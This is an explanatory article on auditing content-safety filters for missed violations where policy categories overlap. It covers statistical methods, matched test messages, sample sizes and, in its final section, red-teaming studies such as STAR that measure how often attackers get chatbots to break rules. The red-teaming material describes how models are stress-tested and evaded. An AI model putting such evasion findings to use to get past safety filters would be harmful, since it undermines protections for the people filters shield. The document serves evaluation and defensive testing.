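Each measure ranks a different cell as the worst. When the gap is weighted by size, the largest cell ranks highest, although its problem is modest. When the gap is used alone, the highest is a cell with only five messages, where three misses could easily be chance. When the gap is weighted by the square root of size, the highest is the combination of harassment and privacy, which a developer should probably check first.

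### Multicalibration

Kearns and colleagues compare error rates, while Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, ask whether a classifier's probabilities are right in every group. Suppose an event is certain for 50 people and impossible for another 50. A classifier that gives all 100 a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on the whole group, since the event happens to half of them. But that probability is too low for the first 50, whose true rate is 1.

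Multicalibration rules this out if the first 50 are one of the groups in a chosen family. For every group S in the family and every score v, it requires

|v − average true probability among members of S with score v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The definition exempts a small fraction of each group, at most α, and the guarantees apply only to groups above a minimum size. A program must also be able to tell from an individual's data whether they belong to the group, for example by checking a combination of four attributes. The filter that gave a score of 0.3 to 100 two-category messages, 75 of which were violations, would fail this test if "touches on two categories" were one of the groups.

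Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that making a predictor multicalibrated barely reduces its accuracy, as measured by squared error. The number of labelled examples their theorem gives as sufficient grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but much faster as groups get rarer. Reducing the minimum group size from 2% of the population to 0.2% multiplies it by about 32.

Research on subgroup fairness also explains why unequal error rates don't always indicate a flaw. A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, and nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. But if a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of rain, both dry days in the first city were false alarms and none of the eight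 dry days in the second were.

A filter can miss more violations in one cell because the messages there are more ambiguous. If it scores them at 0.4 and 40% of them are violations, the scores are accurate, and the developer should consider a lower threshold or human review. If 75% are violations, the model is underestimating the risk.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor who checks 78 cells will probably find some that look bad by chance. For the two overlaps in the table, the 95% lower bound on the miss rate would be about 49% for harassment and privacy and 19% for privacy and self-harm if each were the only cell tested. Both are well above the overall rate of 10%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple tests, divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 78. This lowers the bounds to about 44% and 4%, so only the harassment and privacy cell still looks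 worse than the overall rate.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use a bootstrap that takes account of overlap between groups. This matters because a message in "harassment and privacy" also counts towards "harassment". Their method needs only labelled data and the classifier's decisions:

1. Resample the audit data with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how much its gap has changed from the original data, and multiply the change by a weight that is larger for larger groups.
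3. Record the largest weighted change across all groups.
4. Repeat this, for example, 500 times, and find the value that 95% of the recorded changes stay below. Dividing it by a group's weight gives that group's margin of error.

With enough data, all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability. Without the weights, the smallest groups would determine the largest change, and every group would get the same very wide margin. For groups above a chosen size, the recommended weight is proportional to the square root of the group's share, much as in the measure by Guy and colleagues. Below that size, the margin grows very quickly as groups shrink. With the cutoff at 1% of the data, as in their experiments, a cell with 0.1% gets a margin 100 times as wide as a cell with 1%, though its sampling error would be only about three times as large. That bound is too wide to be useful, so an auditor who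 cares about rare cells has to collect more examples of them.

The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, bounds that should have all held at once in 90% of trials did so in 81% of trials with 200 data points and 88% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès offer a less strict auditing method. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false-positive rate at least 5 percentage points above average. Earlier work had found a higher rate for Black defendants. Cherian and Candès traced this mainly to younger Black defendants, and they flagged nearly every group under 25, whatever their race.

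When there are too many possible groups to list, they suggest splitting the data. The auditor uses one half to find suspicious groups, for example with a decision tree, and tests only those groups on the other half. The same procedure would also work for the groups that Kearns and colleagues' second model finds.

### When the group is part of the answer

In fairness work, group membership is usually recorded separately from the outcome being predicted. A court, for example, knows a defendant's age before anyone knows whether they will reoffend. Some cells in a filter audit are similar, since an auditor can record a message's dialect without deciding whether it breaks a rule. But to place a message in an overlap cell such as "harassment and privacy", the auditor has to decide which rules it breaks, which is what the filter is supposed to determine.

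With only two policy categories, such as harassment and privacy, gerrymandering can't completely hide a filter's weak recall on messages that violate both. Every violating message that isn't harassment violates only privacy, so if recall for harassment equals overall recall, recall for privacy-only messages must equal it too. Likewise, if recall for privacy equals overall recall, so does recall for harassment-only messages. When both conditions hold, recall on the overlap must also equal overall recall. If the overlap is rare, however, the difference that a weak overlap makes to each category's recall can still be too small to notice.

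With three categories, the overlap can hide completely. Here is an invented filter tested on equal numbers of six kinds of message:

| Message violates | Caught |
|---|---|
| Harassment only | 80% |
| Privacy only | 100% |
| Self-harm only | 60% |
| Harassment and privacy | 60% |
| Harassment and self-harm | 100% |
| Privacy and self-harm | 80% |

Recall is 80% overall and 80% each for harassment, privacy and self-harm. But the filter misses 40% of messages that combine harassment and privacy and none that violate only privacy, an excess miss rate of 40 percentage points.

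Subgroup audits also use a different baseline. Kearns and colleagues compare each group with the overall rate, while the excess miss rate compares an overlap with its own parts. In the earlier example, the overlap had a 15% miss rate and an excess of 5 points, but the filter's overall miss rate was 19%, so the overlap looks better than average. A developer using a subgroup audit would focus on the privacy-only messages, where the miss rate was 30%. That may well be the right priority, but the audit wouldn't reveal the overlap's excess.

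An auditor can adapt simultaneous bounds to estimate how much a filter's miss rate rises where two policy categories overlap. For each pair, the auditor calculates a lower bound on the difference between the overlap's miss rate and each single-category rate, then takes the higher of the two bounds. For 78 pairs, this means 156 comparisons. If all the bounds hold, none overstates an excess miss rate, so this method also avoids the bias that comes from subtracting the lower of two noisy estimates.

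Multicalibration doesn't work as a test when groups are defined by which rules a message breaks, because membership then depends on the outcome the filter is predicting. Suppose a filter gives 1,000 messages a score of 0.8 and 800 of them are violations, which is perfect calibration. If 100 of the 800 break two rules, every message in that group of 100 is a violation, so the only calibrated score for the group is 1. A filter could pass only by being certain about every such message. The auditor should instead use groups that a program can identify before anyone labels the message, such as messages with two category scores above 0.2.

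The other methods can handle cells defined by the true labels. The scores of Kearns and colleagues require only a list of the violating messages in each cell, and Cherian and Candès explicitly allow groups that depend on the outcome. But both methods assume the list is correct.

### Errors in the grouping

Small labelling errors can badly distort the measured miss rate of a rare cell. Suppose 200 of 10,000 violating messages break two rules, and a filter misses 55% of these and 9% of the rest. Annotators recognise 160 of the 200 overlaps and wrongly mark 2% of the other messages, or 196, as overlaps. The labelled cell then has 356 messages, fewer than half of which are real overlaps, and its miss rate is about 30%, compared with 55% for the real overlaps. A simultaneous bound would be valid for the labelled cell but not for the real one, and more data would tighten the estimate around 30%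 without correcting the error.

Annotators can also miss the same violations as the filter. The filter in this example catches 90 of the 200 overlaps and misses 110. If annotators recognise both violations in all 90 but in only half of the 110, because people also overlook subtly disclosed addresses, the miss rate appears to be 55 out of 145, or 38%, when it is actually 55%. This risk is probably greater when the second labeller is a language model similar to the filter. Llama Guard 3, for instance, almost never gave a prompt two categories when da Cruz Filho and colleagues used it to label training data. An audit that relied on those labels would have had almost no overlaps to test.

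Grouping messages by the similarity of their embeddings has a different weakness. A program assigns every message to a cluster, so the statistical guarantees hold for the clusters, but a cluster may contain only a few overlaps. If 100 overlaps with a 60% miss rate share a cluster with 900 other messages at 10%, the cluster's miss rate is an unremarkable 15%. Embeddings from the filter's own model may be especially unhelpful. If the model gives little weight to addresses in threatening messages, it may place those messages next to ordinary threats.

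Fairness researchers face a related problem when they don't know people's race or sex and have to use a proxy. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, prove a bound for this case:

true violation ≤ violation measured on the proxy group + min(e, √(MSE × e))

Here e is the share of all people whose group membership the proxy gets wrong, and MSE is the classifier's mean squared error. Violations are weighted by group size. In a test on income data without race, the researchers could guarantee that no group's violation exceeded 0.21, and they lowered this bound to 0.13 by recalibrating the model on the proxy groups.

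Such a guarantee can be uninformative for a rare group. If 2% of messages contain both an insult and a home address, the weighted violation for that group can't exceed 0.02, however bad the filter is. A labeller that gets membership wrong for 2.4% of messages can add as much as 0.024 to the bound, which is more than the largest possible violation. The auditor would then learn nothing about the worst case from the bound, even though the labeller is 97.6% accurate.

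Newer work corrects errors in the outcome labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate calibration errors without a full set of correct labels. One of its settings resembles a platform with some confirmed violations and many unlabelled messages. Suppose 10% of all messages are violations and 5% of the confirmed violations fall in a certain group. Violations in that group then make up 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of all messages. If the group contains 1% of all messages, half of its messages are violations, and an average score of 0.3 would be much too low. The method assumes that the confirmed violations are a random sample of all violations, which is doubtful if moderators mostly find the obvious ones. It also requires the auditor to know who is in the group, so it can't help with a cell whose membership is uncertain.

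To correct the grouping, the auditor needs to know how the labels go wrong. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines gaps in measures such as false-negative rates when analysts have only estimated probabilities of group membership. A key factor is how strongly the outcome still depends on the true group once the estimate is known. In the example with 356 labelled overlaps, the dependence is strong because the filter misses 55% of the real overlaps and 9% of the others.

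A careful second review of a sample from the labelled cell could reveal that only 45% of its messages are real overlaps. If the auditor also knows that the filter misses 9% of other messages, the true rate follows from the observed one:

(0.30 − 0.55 × 0.09) / 0.45 ≈ 0.55

This gives the right answer only if annotators are as likely to recognise the overlaps the filter misses as the ones it catches. If they tend to overlook the same addresses as the filter, the messages containing them never enter the labelled cell. To find those messages, the reviewers would also have to recheck a sample of messages labelled as harassment alone.

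## Choosing test cases and sample sizes

Messages that combine two violations are rare in most traffic, and annotators can miss the second violation. An auditor who writes the test messages can produce as many as needed and knows which rules each one breaks. These messages may not resemble real ones, so a sample of real traffic is still a useful check.

### Counting and ranking the combinations

A policy with fifteen categories, like the list behind GuardZoo, has 105 pairs, 455 triples, and 2^15 = 32,768 possible sets of violated categories, including the empty set. No audit can test every set, so it makes sense to start with the pairs.

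Some pairs can't occur. *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021) discusses the same problem in ordinary software, where testers leave out impossible combinations. For example, an online shop might not offer same-day delivery abroad. In a safety policy, hateful threats may be a subcategory of hate, so every hateful threat is also hate. "Hate and hateful threats" is then not an overlap between two harms, and its excess miss rate can't be calculated because no message breaks only the narrower rule. The auditor should rule out pairs by reading the definitions. A pair's absence from an existing dataset proves little, since annotators may have recorded only one violation per message.

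*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *combinatorial coverage* as the share of valid combinations that appear in the data. If ten of the 105 pairs are impossible and a test set contains 57 of the other 95, its coverage is 60%. A pair counts as covered even if it has only one message, so the auditor should also count the pairs that have enough messages to estimate a miss rate.

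The auditor can rank the valid pairs by multiplying how often each one probably occurs by how much harm a miss would do. These are invented figures:

| Pair | Messages per month | Harm from one miss | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and privacy | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Hate and sexual content | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Child exploitation and privacy | 3 | 100 | 300 |
| Defamation and intellectual property | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |

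It is hard to estimate how often two categories of violation occur together. Multiplying their separate frequencies treats them as independent, which gives far too low a number for violations that tend to go together, such as threats and addresses. Counting the cases that the filter flags leaves out the ones it misses. Rough guesses are enough to rank the pairs, but the auditor should also test a few pairs chosen at random, in case the filter has a weakness that nobody thought of.

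### Why seven tests are not enough

Software testers often use covering arrays to test many combinations at once. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of a chosen number of settings appears at least once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. It has 10^20 possible configurations, but 180 tests can cover every pair of values. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate these arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

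Covering arrays work well if most faults depend on only a few settings. Kuhn and colleagues review 109 medical device recalls and report that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. The most complex flaw depended on four conditions. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure depended on more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends testing combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance.

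The rule has exceptions. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports that in train-control software, tests of all pairs found 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, and tests of all four-way combinations found only 60%. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that other kinds of software need their own studies.

Testing every pair of categories can miss failures that occur only when three overlap. For example, suppose training on single labels has taught a filter to split its confidence among violations. A threshold of 0.4 would catch content with two violations that score 0.5 each but miss content with three that score 0.33 each.

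Covering arrays have a more serious problem when the factors are policy categories. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) gives a formula for the largest number of on/off factors that a given number of tests can cover in pairs. For seven tests, that number is 15, so seven messages can cover all four states of every pair among 15 categories: both violated, only the first, only the second, and neither.

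In the standard version of this array, the first message violates all fifteen categories and each of the other six violates five. Of the 105 pairs of categories, 45 appear only in the first message. The other 60 also appear in one of the other six messages, always with three other violations.

Suppose a filter can't detect harassment or privacy violations when they occur together, but detects everything else. It will still block all seven messages, because each contains at least one other violation. The filter passes the test even though it would miss every message that contains only a threat and an address.

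This happens because the union rule reverses the usual logic of software testing. Jin and colleagues define a test as failing if it contains at least one faulty combination, so adding combinations to a test gives it more chances to reveal a fault. Under the union rule, a filter misses a message only if every detector misses it, so adding violations to a message gives the filter more chances to block it.

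Software can have a similar problem, which Yılmaz, Dumlu and colleagues (2014) call masking in *Reducing masking effects in combinatorial interaction testing*. One failure can stop a program before it reaches the other combinations in the test. Their method is to look for the likely cause of each failure, then generate new tests that avoid it. With a filter, successful detections cause the masking, and the simplest solution is to write messages that contain only the two violations of interest.

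The auditor should also record each category's output as well as the final decision. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a related method for image classifiers, LV-CIT, which combines pictures of known objects so that every small combination of labels appears. If a classifier reports every label, a tester can see that it detected a dog in the combined picture but missed a bicycle. Recording category outputs would also make the seven-message test more informative, but one message still can't establish a miss rate. A filter may also treat a message with five violations differently from one with two.

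Covering arrays are still useful for attributes that don't cause a block by themselves. An auditor could keep a threat and an address in every message while varying the message's dialect, length and tone, and the position of the address. With three options for each, there are 81 combinations, but nine can cover every pair of options. The auditor could write several messages for each of the nine. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing language-model applications, uses a similar method, based on combinations of four features, as a baseline because a full grid would be too large.

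They also suit tests for false alarms. For example, a permitted news report might mention weapons, suicide and a hate group. False alarms accumulate under the union rule, so putting several sensitive subjects in one message makes errors easier to find.

### Starting with combinations that failed before

Even where covering arrays are appropriate, they may not be the fastest way to find failures. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about images. It used 1,500 questions and altered the image (with changes such as blur and noise), the wording (with changes such as typing errors) or both. The image and the wording could each be changed in five ways at four strengths, so every question had 40 tests with one change and 400 with two.

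Two Qwen models passed the original question and all 40 single-change tests for 540 and 658 questions, respectively. They failed at least one combined test on 29% and 26% of these questions. Those percentages overstate the problem, because each question had 400 combined tests, and the models failed under 0.6% of them. But most of the failures were reproducible. When the researchers repeated the failed tests, the models failed about 90% of them again, compared with under 1% of similar tests they had previously passed.

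Wan and Wang then compared several ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that most often failed in other models | 80% | 80% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |

In tests with blur and typing errors, past failures were the best guide to choosing test cases, even though they came from other models. A developer who has audited an earlier filter should therefore start with the pairs of policy categories that it handled badly. This evidence is indirect because blur and typing errors don't change the correct answer, whereas a second policy violation is another reason for a filter to block the content.

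### Four versions of the same message

To measure an excess miss rate, the auditor needs to know what happens when only the combination changes. A matched set does this with four versions of the same message. Here is one for a café owner's public reply to a bad review:

| Version | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Please think about deleting your review. | Our café is at 12 Mill Lane. |
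| Threat only | Delete your review or you'll get hurt. | Our café is at 12 Mill Lane. |
| Address only | Please think about deleting your review. | Your house is at 12 Mill Lane. |
| Both | Delete your review or you'll get hurt. | Your house is at 12 Mill Lane. |

All four versions have the same topic and nearly the same length. The threat and the exposed address are worded the same way wherever each appears. The harmless versions also contain a street address, so auditors can detect a filter that reacts to any address because it will block them.

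Severity is harder to hold constant. The same threat is more frightening next to the victim's address. Raters can score the seriousness of the threat and of the exposure separately, which shows whether either has changed. If the combined version seems more serious, it should be easier to catch, so a positive excess would be more surprising.

Suppose an auditor writes 200 of these sets, with different topics and wording, and gets these invented results:

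| Version | Harassment output fires | Privacy output fires | Blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Threat only | 179 | 5 | 180 | 10% |
| Address only | 8 | 138 | 140 | 30% |
| Both | 150 | 110 | 164 | 18% |

The excess miss rate is 18% − 10% = 8 percentage points. It arises because the harassment output flags 29 fewer messages when they also expose a home address, and the privacy output flags 28 fewer when they also contain a threat. The privacy output flags only 14 of the 50 combined messages that the harassment output misses.

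The "neither" version gives a false-positive rate, here 2%. It also shows in which sets the filter reacts to something other than the violations. If the filter blocks all four versions of a message, blocking the combined version doesn't show that the filter recognised the threat or the exposure. With raw scores from all four versions, the auditor can calculate the interaction term used earlier for images and prompts.

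Because the versions are matched, the auditor can compare them within each set. Suppose that in 24 sets the filter blocks the threat-only version but misses the combined one, and that in 8 sets it does the reverse. The difference of 16 sets out of 200 is the 8-point excess, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If adding the address made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. This is good evidence if the auditor chose the pair in advance, but much weaker evidence if the pair was the worst of 105.

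### How many messages each pair needs

Suppose the auditor wants to show that a filter misses fewer than 5% of the messages in a cell. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent messages would be 0.95^n. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so about 60 messages without a miss are enough for 95% confidence. Testing 105 pairs with 60 messages each takes 6,300 messages.

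For all 105 conclusions to hold at once with 95% confidence, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to about 150 messages per cell, or 15,750 in total. Cherian and Candès have a less wasteful method for overlapping groups, but it would save few messages here because each combined message belongs to only one pair.

Sixty messages is a minimum, and few filters are good enough to pass. Even a filter with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching all 60. If it misses one, the auditor needs 93 messages in total to reach the same conclusion.

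Comparing two miss rates takes more data. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with an average of p, the approximate number of messages in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false finding, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For miss rates of 5% and 15%, n is about 140.

| Goal | Messages needed |
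|---|---|
| Show that one cell's miss rate is below 5%, with no misses | 59 |
| The same, with one miss | 93 |
| The same for 105 cells at once, with no misses | 150 per cell |
| Distinguish miss rates of 5% and 15% | 140 in each group |
| The same for 105 comparisons | 340 in each group |

Matched sets can reduce the sample size needed. If the filter misses the combined version whenever it misses the single-violation version, about 75 sets are enough to distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 15% miss rate. If the misses are unrelated, matching doesn't help and the auditor still needs about 140 sets.

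All these calculations assume the messages are independent, which is doubtful if the auditor makes many of them from the same template. Suppose 60 messages come from ten templates, six from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. They then provide only about as much information as 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 17 independent messages. If the filter misses none of them, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 16%, well above the 5% the auditor hoped to show. Writing new templates is therefore more useful than swapping names in old ones.

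### Finding weak pairs and confirming them

Running the full comparison on all 95 valid pairs, with the correction for multiple tests, would take about 126,000 messages. An auditor can save most of this by working in two stages:

1. Write 60 matched sets for each pair, which makes 95 × 60 × 4 = 22,800 messages.
2. Choose the ten pairs with the highest excess miss rates. For each, note which of the two categories had the lower miss rate alone.
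3. Write 240 new sets for each of the ten pairs, or 9,600 messages. Compare the combined version with the category noted in step 2.

The second stage has only ten comparisons to correct for, so 240 sets per pair are enough to distinguish 5% from 15%. The whole audit takes 32,400 messages. However, a weak pair can look fine in the first stage. If one pair's miss rate rises from 5% to 15% and all the others stay at 5%, the weak pair has about an 85% chance of making the top ten. With 30 sets per pair instead of 60, its chance is about two in three.

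The second stage needs new messages because the worst results in any subgroup audit are partly due to chance. Even if the filter missed 5% of every version in every pair, the ten worst pairs would typically show an excess of about 7 points or more, assuming 60 sets per pair and independent misses.

A new message from a template that has already been used isn't really a new test case, so all the messages from one template should stay in the same stage of the audit. Wan and Wang had a similar problem because some of their questions shared an image. They kept all the questions about an image together when they split their data into one part for learning which tests to run and another for evaluating that choice.

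### Sharing information between pairs

A hierarchical model can produce steadier estimates for small cells by combining each cell's results with those of related cells. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give the example of a set of 5,000 patients that included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. They fit a regression that includes each attribute and every combination, with a penalty that pulls the effects towards zero. This gave considerably more accurate estimates than treating each group separately, especially for small groups.

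For a filter, the model might first predict a pair's miss rate from its two categories, then adjust the prediction using the pair's own results:

pooled estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical amount by which pairs differ from their predicted rates, and s² is the variance due to the small sample. Suppose the model predicts a 10% miss rate, but the filter misses 8 of 20 messages, or 40%. If τ is 5 percentage points and s² is 0.0045, as in the earlier example with 20 messages per cell, then w is about 0.36 and the pooled estimate is 21%. With 200 messages and the same observed rate, the pooled estimate would be 35%.

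The pooled estimate of 21% is better if the 40% was mostly bad luck, but if the filter really does miss 40% of these messages, pooling has hidden much of the problem. The model estimates τ from all the pairs, so if 94 pairs are ordinary and the filter fails badly on one, τ will be small and the model will pull that pair's estimate strongly towards the rate its categories predict. A model that leaves out the interaction between categories is worse, because it assumes that every pair matches that prediction. An auditor can use pooled estimates to decide which pairs to test next, but should report the raw counts beside them and shouldn't declare a pair safe because its neighbours are.

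### Checking the labels

Even when the auditor knows which violations each message is supposed to contain, other people may disagree. For their tests, Wan and Wang had two annotators check whether 300 altered questions, spread evenly across the kinds and strengths of change, had kept their meaning. The annotators found that all 300 had.

Policy violations are harder to judge, so at least three raters should read each message without seeing the filter's verdict. Each rater should see only one version from a set, because comparing versions would reveal the intended labels. Raters should mark every category that applies, and the auditor can then keep the sets in which most raters of each version chose its intended labels. If each version independently has a 90% chance of passing, about 66% of sets (0.9⁴) will remain, so the auditor would need to write about 370 to end up with 240.

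Dropping disputed sets makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. A vague threat is more likely than an open one to divide the raters, and probably also to get past the filter. The auditor should therefore report results for the disputed sets separately.

### Setting the false-positive rate first

If one filter misses 10% of combined violations and another misses 18%, the first may just block more of everything. To compare them fairly, the auditor should adjust their thresholds until both block the same share of permitted messages, such as 2%. Doing this before looking at how the filters handle the pairs removes the temptation to choose thresholds that favour one filter.

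This step needs its own permitted messages, taken mostly from ordinary traffic. With 2,000 of them, a measured false-positive rate of 2% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The "neither" versions aren't a good substitute because they are deliberately written to come close to violating a policy, but their false-positive rate is worth reporting separately. If one filter returns only a yes-or-no verdict and has no threshold to change, the auditor can adjust the other filter to match it.

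The excess miss rate can also change with the threshold. If two violations each score 0.45 when they appear together and 0.8 when they appear alone, the filter misses the combination at a threshold of 0.5 and catches it at 0.4. The results therefore apply only to the thresholds the auditor tested, and a developer who changes a threshold should run the sets again.

### Predicting triples from pairs

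Testing the 455 triples would take several times as much work as testing the pairs. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a way to predict results for larger combinations from smaller ones. The system tests a model with one or two changes to its input at a time, such as blur and brightness. It then trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict accuracy with three or four changes.

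Three kinds of change at six levels each, counting "no change" as a level, give 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 that contain at most two changes and predicts the other 125. This cuts the number of model runs by 58%, and stopping a test early once its result has settled can cut it further. Arif and colleagues tried it on four image tasks and on one text task, where a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. They report an average error below 7% over groups of tests. On one task, the error reached 10.9 percentage points in a group that contained only untested three-way combinations with the changes at their strongest.

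An error that large would matter in a filter audit, since it equals the difference between miss rates of 5% and 15%. Arif and colleagues also acknowledge that the system may be wrong when three changes interact in a way that doesn't appear in any pair. They found that running a modest number of the three-way tests improved the predictions.

Blur and typing errors usually make a model's task harder. If it keeps 90% accuracy under one change and 80% under another, and the effects are independent, its expected accuracy under both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A second policy violation, however, can make a message easier to catch. A random forest could learn either pattern, but Arif and colleagues did not test it on policy categories.

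TestifAI also has to run all the pairs, so it wouldn't reduce the largest part of the audit described here. It would be more useful for testing variations in dialect, spelling and length while holding the violations constant. For triples of categories, an auditor could use its predictions to choose which ones should get their own matched sets. Auditors also need adversarial testing to find failures that only a deliberate search would uncover.

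## Red-teaming for combinations

Red-teamers, who can be people or other AI models, attack an AI system on purpose to find its failures. Unlike a fixed set of test messages, a red-teamer can read the system's response and adjust the next attempt, and so may find a weak combination that the auditor never thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names this adaptability as a key advantage over benchmarks, but warns that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low.

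### Why testers leave combinations unexplored

Testers who choose their own targets tend to drift towards familiar subjects and easy attacks, as Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) point out in *STAR*. A tester who gets credit for any violation also has little reason to add a second one to the same message. If testers make 2,000 attempts on a policy with fifteen categories, and 5% of the attempts combine two violations, there are only 100 attempts for the 105 possible pairs of categories.

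Giving testers a list of categories doesn't ensure that they test combinations. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, describes practitioners who looked for variety only within categories they had chosen in advance. One of them started with 22 categories, which form 231 pairs. A team could test all 22 categories without testing any of those pairs.

The wording of the instructions matters too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote the instructions from five real exercises so that each version named one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same attacking model and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. On average, 18.3% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower kind, and 17.3%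 when they also gave a specific example. Some differences were much larger, such as for physical harm, where the success rate against GLM-5.2 fell from 13.9% to about 5% when the instructions became more specific.

An instruction to combine a threat with a home address is already quite specific, so a low success rate for that pair could be due to the instruction rather than a strong filter. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions didn't include. Each of their 45 versions names one kind of harm, so they don't show how testers would handle a combination.

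### Assigning the combination

STAR, from Google DeepMind, is the first detailed case of assigning combinations to human testers. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by choosing random values for up to five parameters:

1. The rule that the chatbot should break.
2. How aggressively to attack (low, medium or high).
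3. The use to imitate, such as looking for information.
4. The topic, which the tester chose before starting.
5. For hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

The group could be one of four races, one of three genders, or a race combined with "male" or "female", for 15 groups in all. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across them, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants from these groups.

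Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from four sources into 20 topics to compare STAR's coverage with that of other exercises. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Source | Three most common topics | Share in these topics |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Bias about women, racism, medical questions | 56% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | Malicious acts, creative and sexual writing, crime | 52% |
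| Public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention | AI training and refusals, financial and personal data, passwords | 43% |
| Conversations that users flagged | Advice, software and images, refusals | 55% |

STAR's conversations were no more spread out than the others, but were concentrated in the areas the researchers had targeted. This is good evidence that assigned instructions let researchers control what testers explore, and weaker evidence that they broaden coverage. Software and images made up 13% of the conversations users had flagged, and none of STAR's.

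STAR also found an effect at intersections. Adding the combination of race and gender to a statistical model that already included their separate effects significantly improved the fit for both hate speech (p = 0.004) and stereotypes (p = 0.016), although neither race nor gender made a significant difference alone. Exploratory tests suggested that the chatbot was more likely to produce hate speech and stereotypes about some groups of non-white women but not others.

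Weidinger and colleagues don't give rates for each group, so the size of the effect is unclear. Part of the effect may also come from the raters, since members of the targeted group judged most of these conversations and one group's raters may have been stricter than another's.

STAR tested a chatbot and assigned one rule at a time, so it didn't measure how filters handle overlap. A developer could adapt it by assigning two rules, such as harassment and privacy. Random assignment would prevent testers from choosing the pairs they found easiest, which could distort comparisons between pairs. The main limit is how much a tester can keep in mind, which is why Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters and two-way combinations of groups.

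### When raters disagree

Two people rated each STAR conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

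Some disagreements were about the rule itself, such as whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes promotes them. Others depended on whether the rater belonged to the targeted group. Members said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders (the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%). The difference was clear for hate speech but not statistically significant for stereotypes. Members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, which outsiders may overlook.

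Whether testers belonged to the targeted group made less difference. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and non-members in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Later work has pursued both ideas. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that the people a stereotype targets should take part in red-teaming because they are experts on the bias and it harms them most. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives an automated attacker a persona, such as a rural retiree. The attacks' success depended more on the personas' stated motivations than on their demographic labels, and some of the generated personas were themselves stereotypes. Telling an automated attacker to act as a young Black woman is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting young Black women as red-teamers.

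### How automated testers choose the next test

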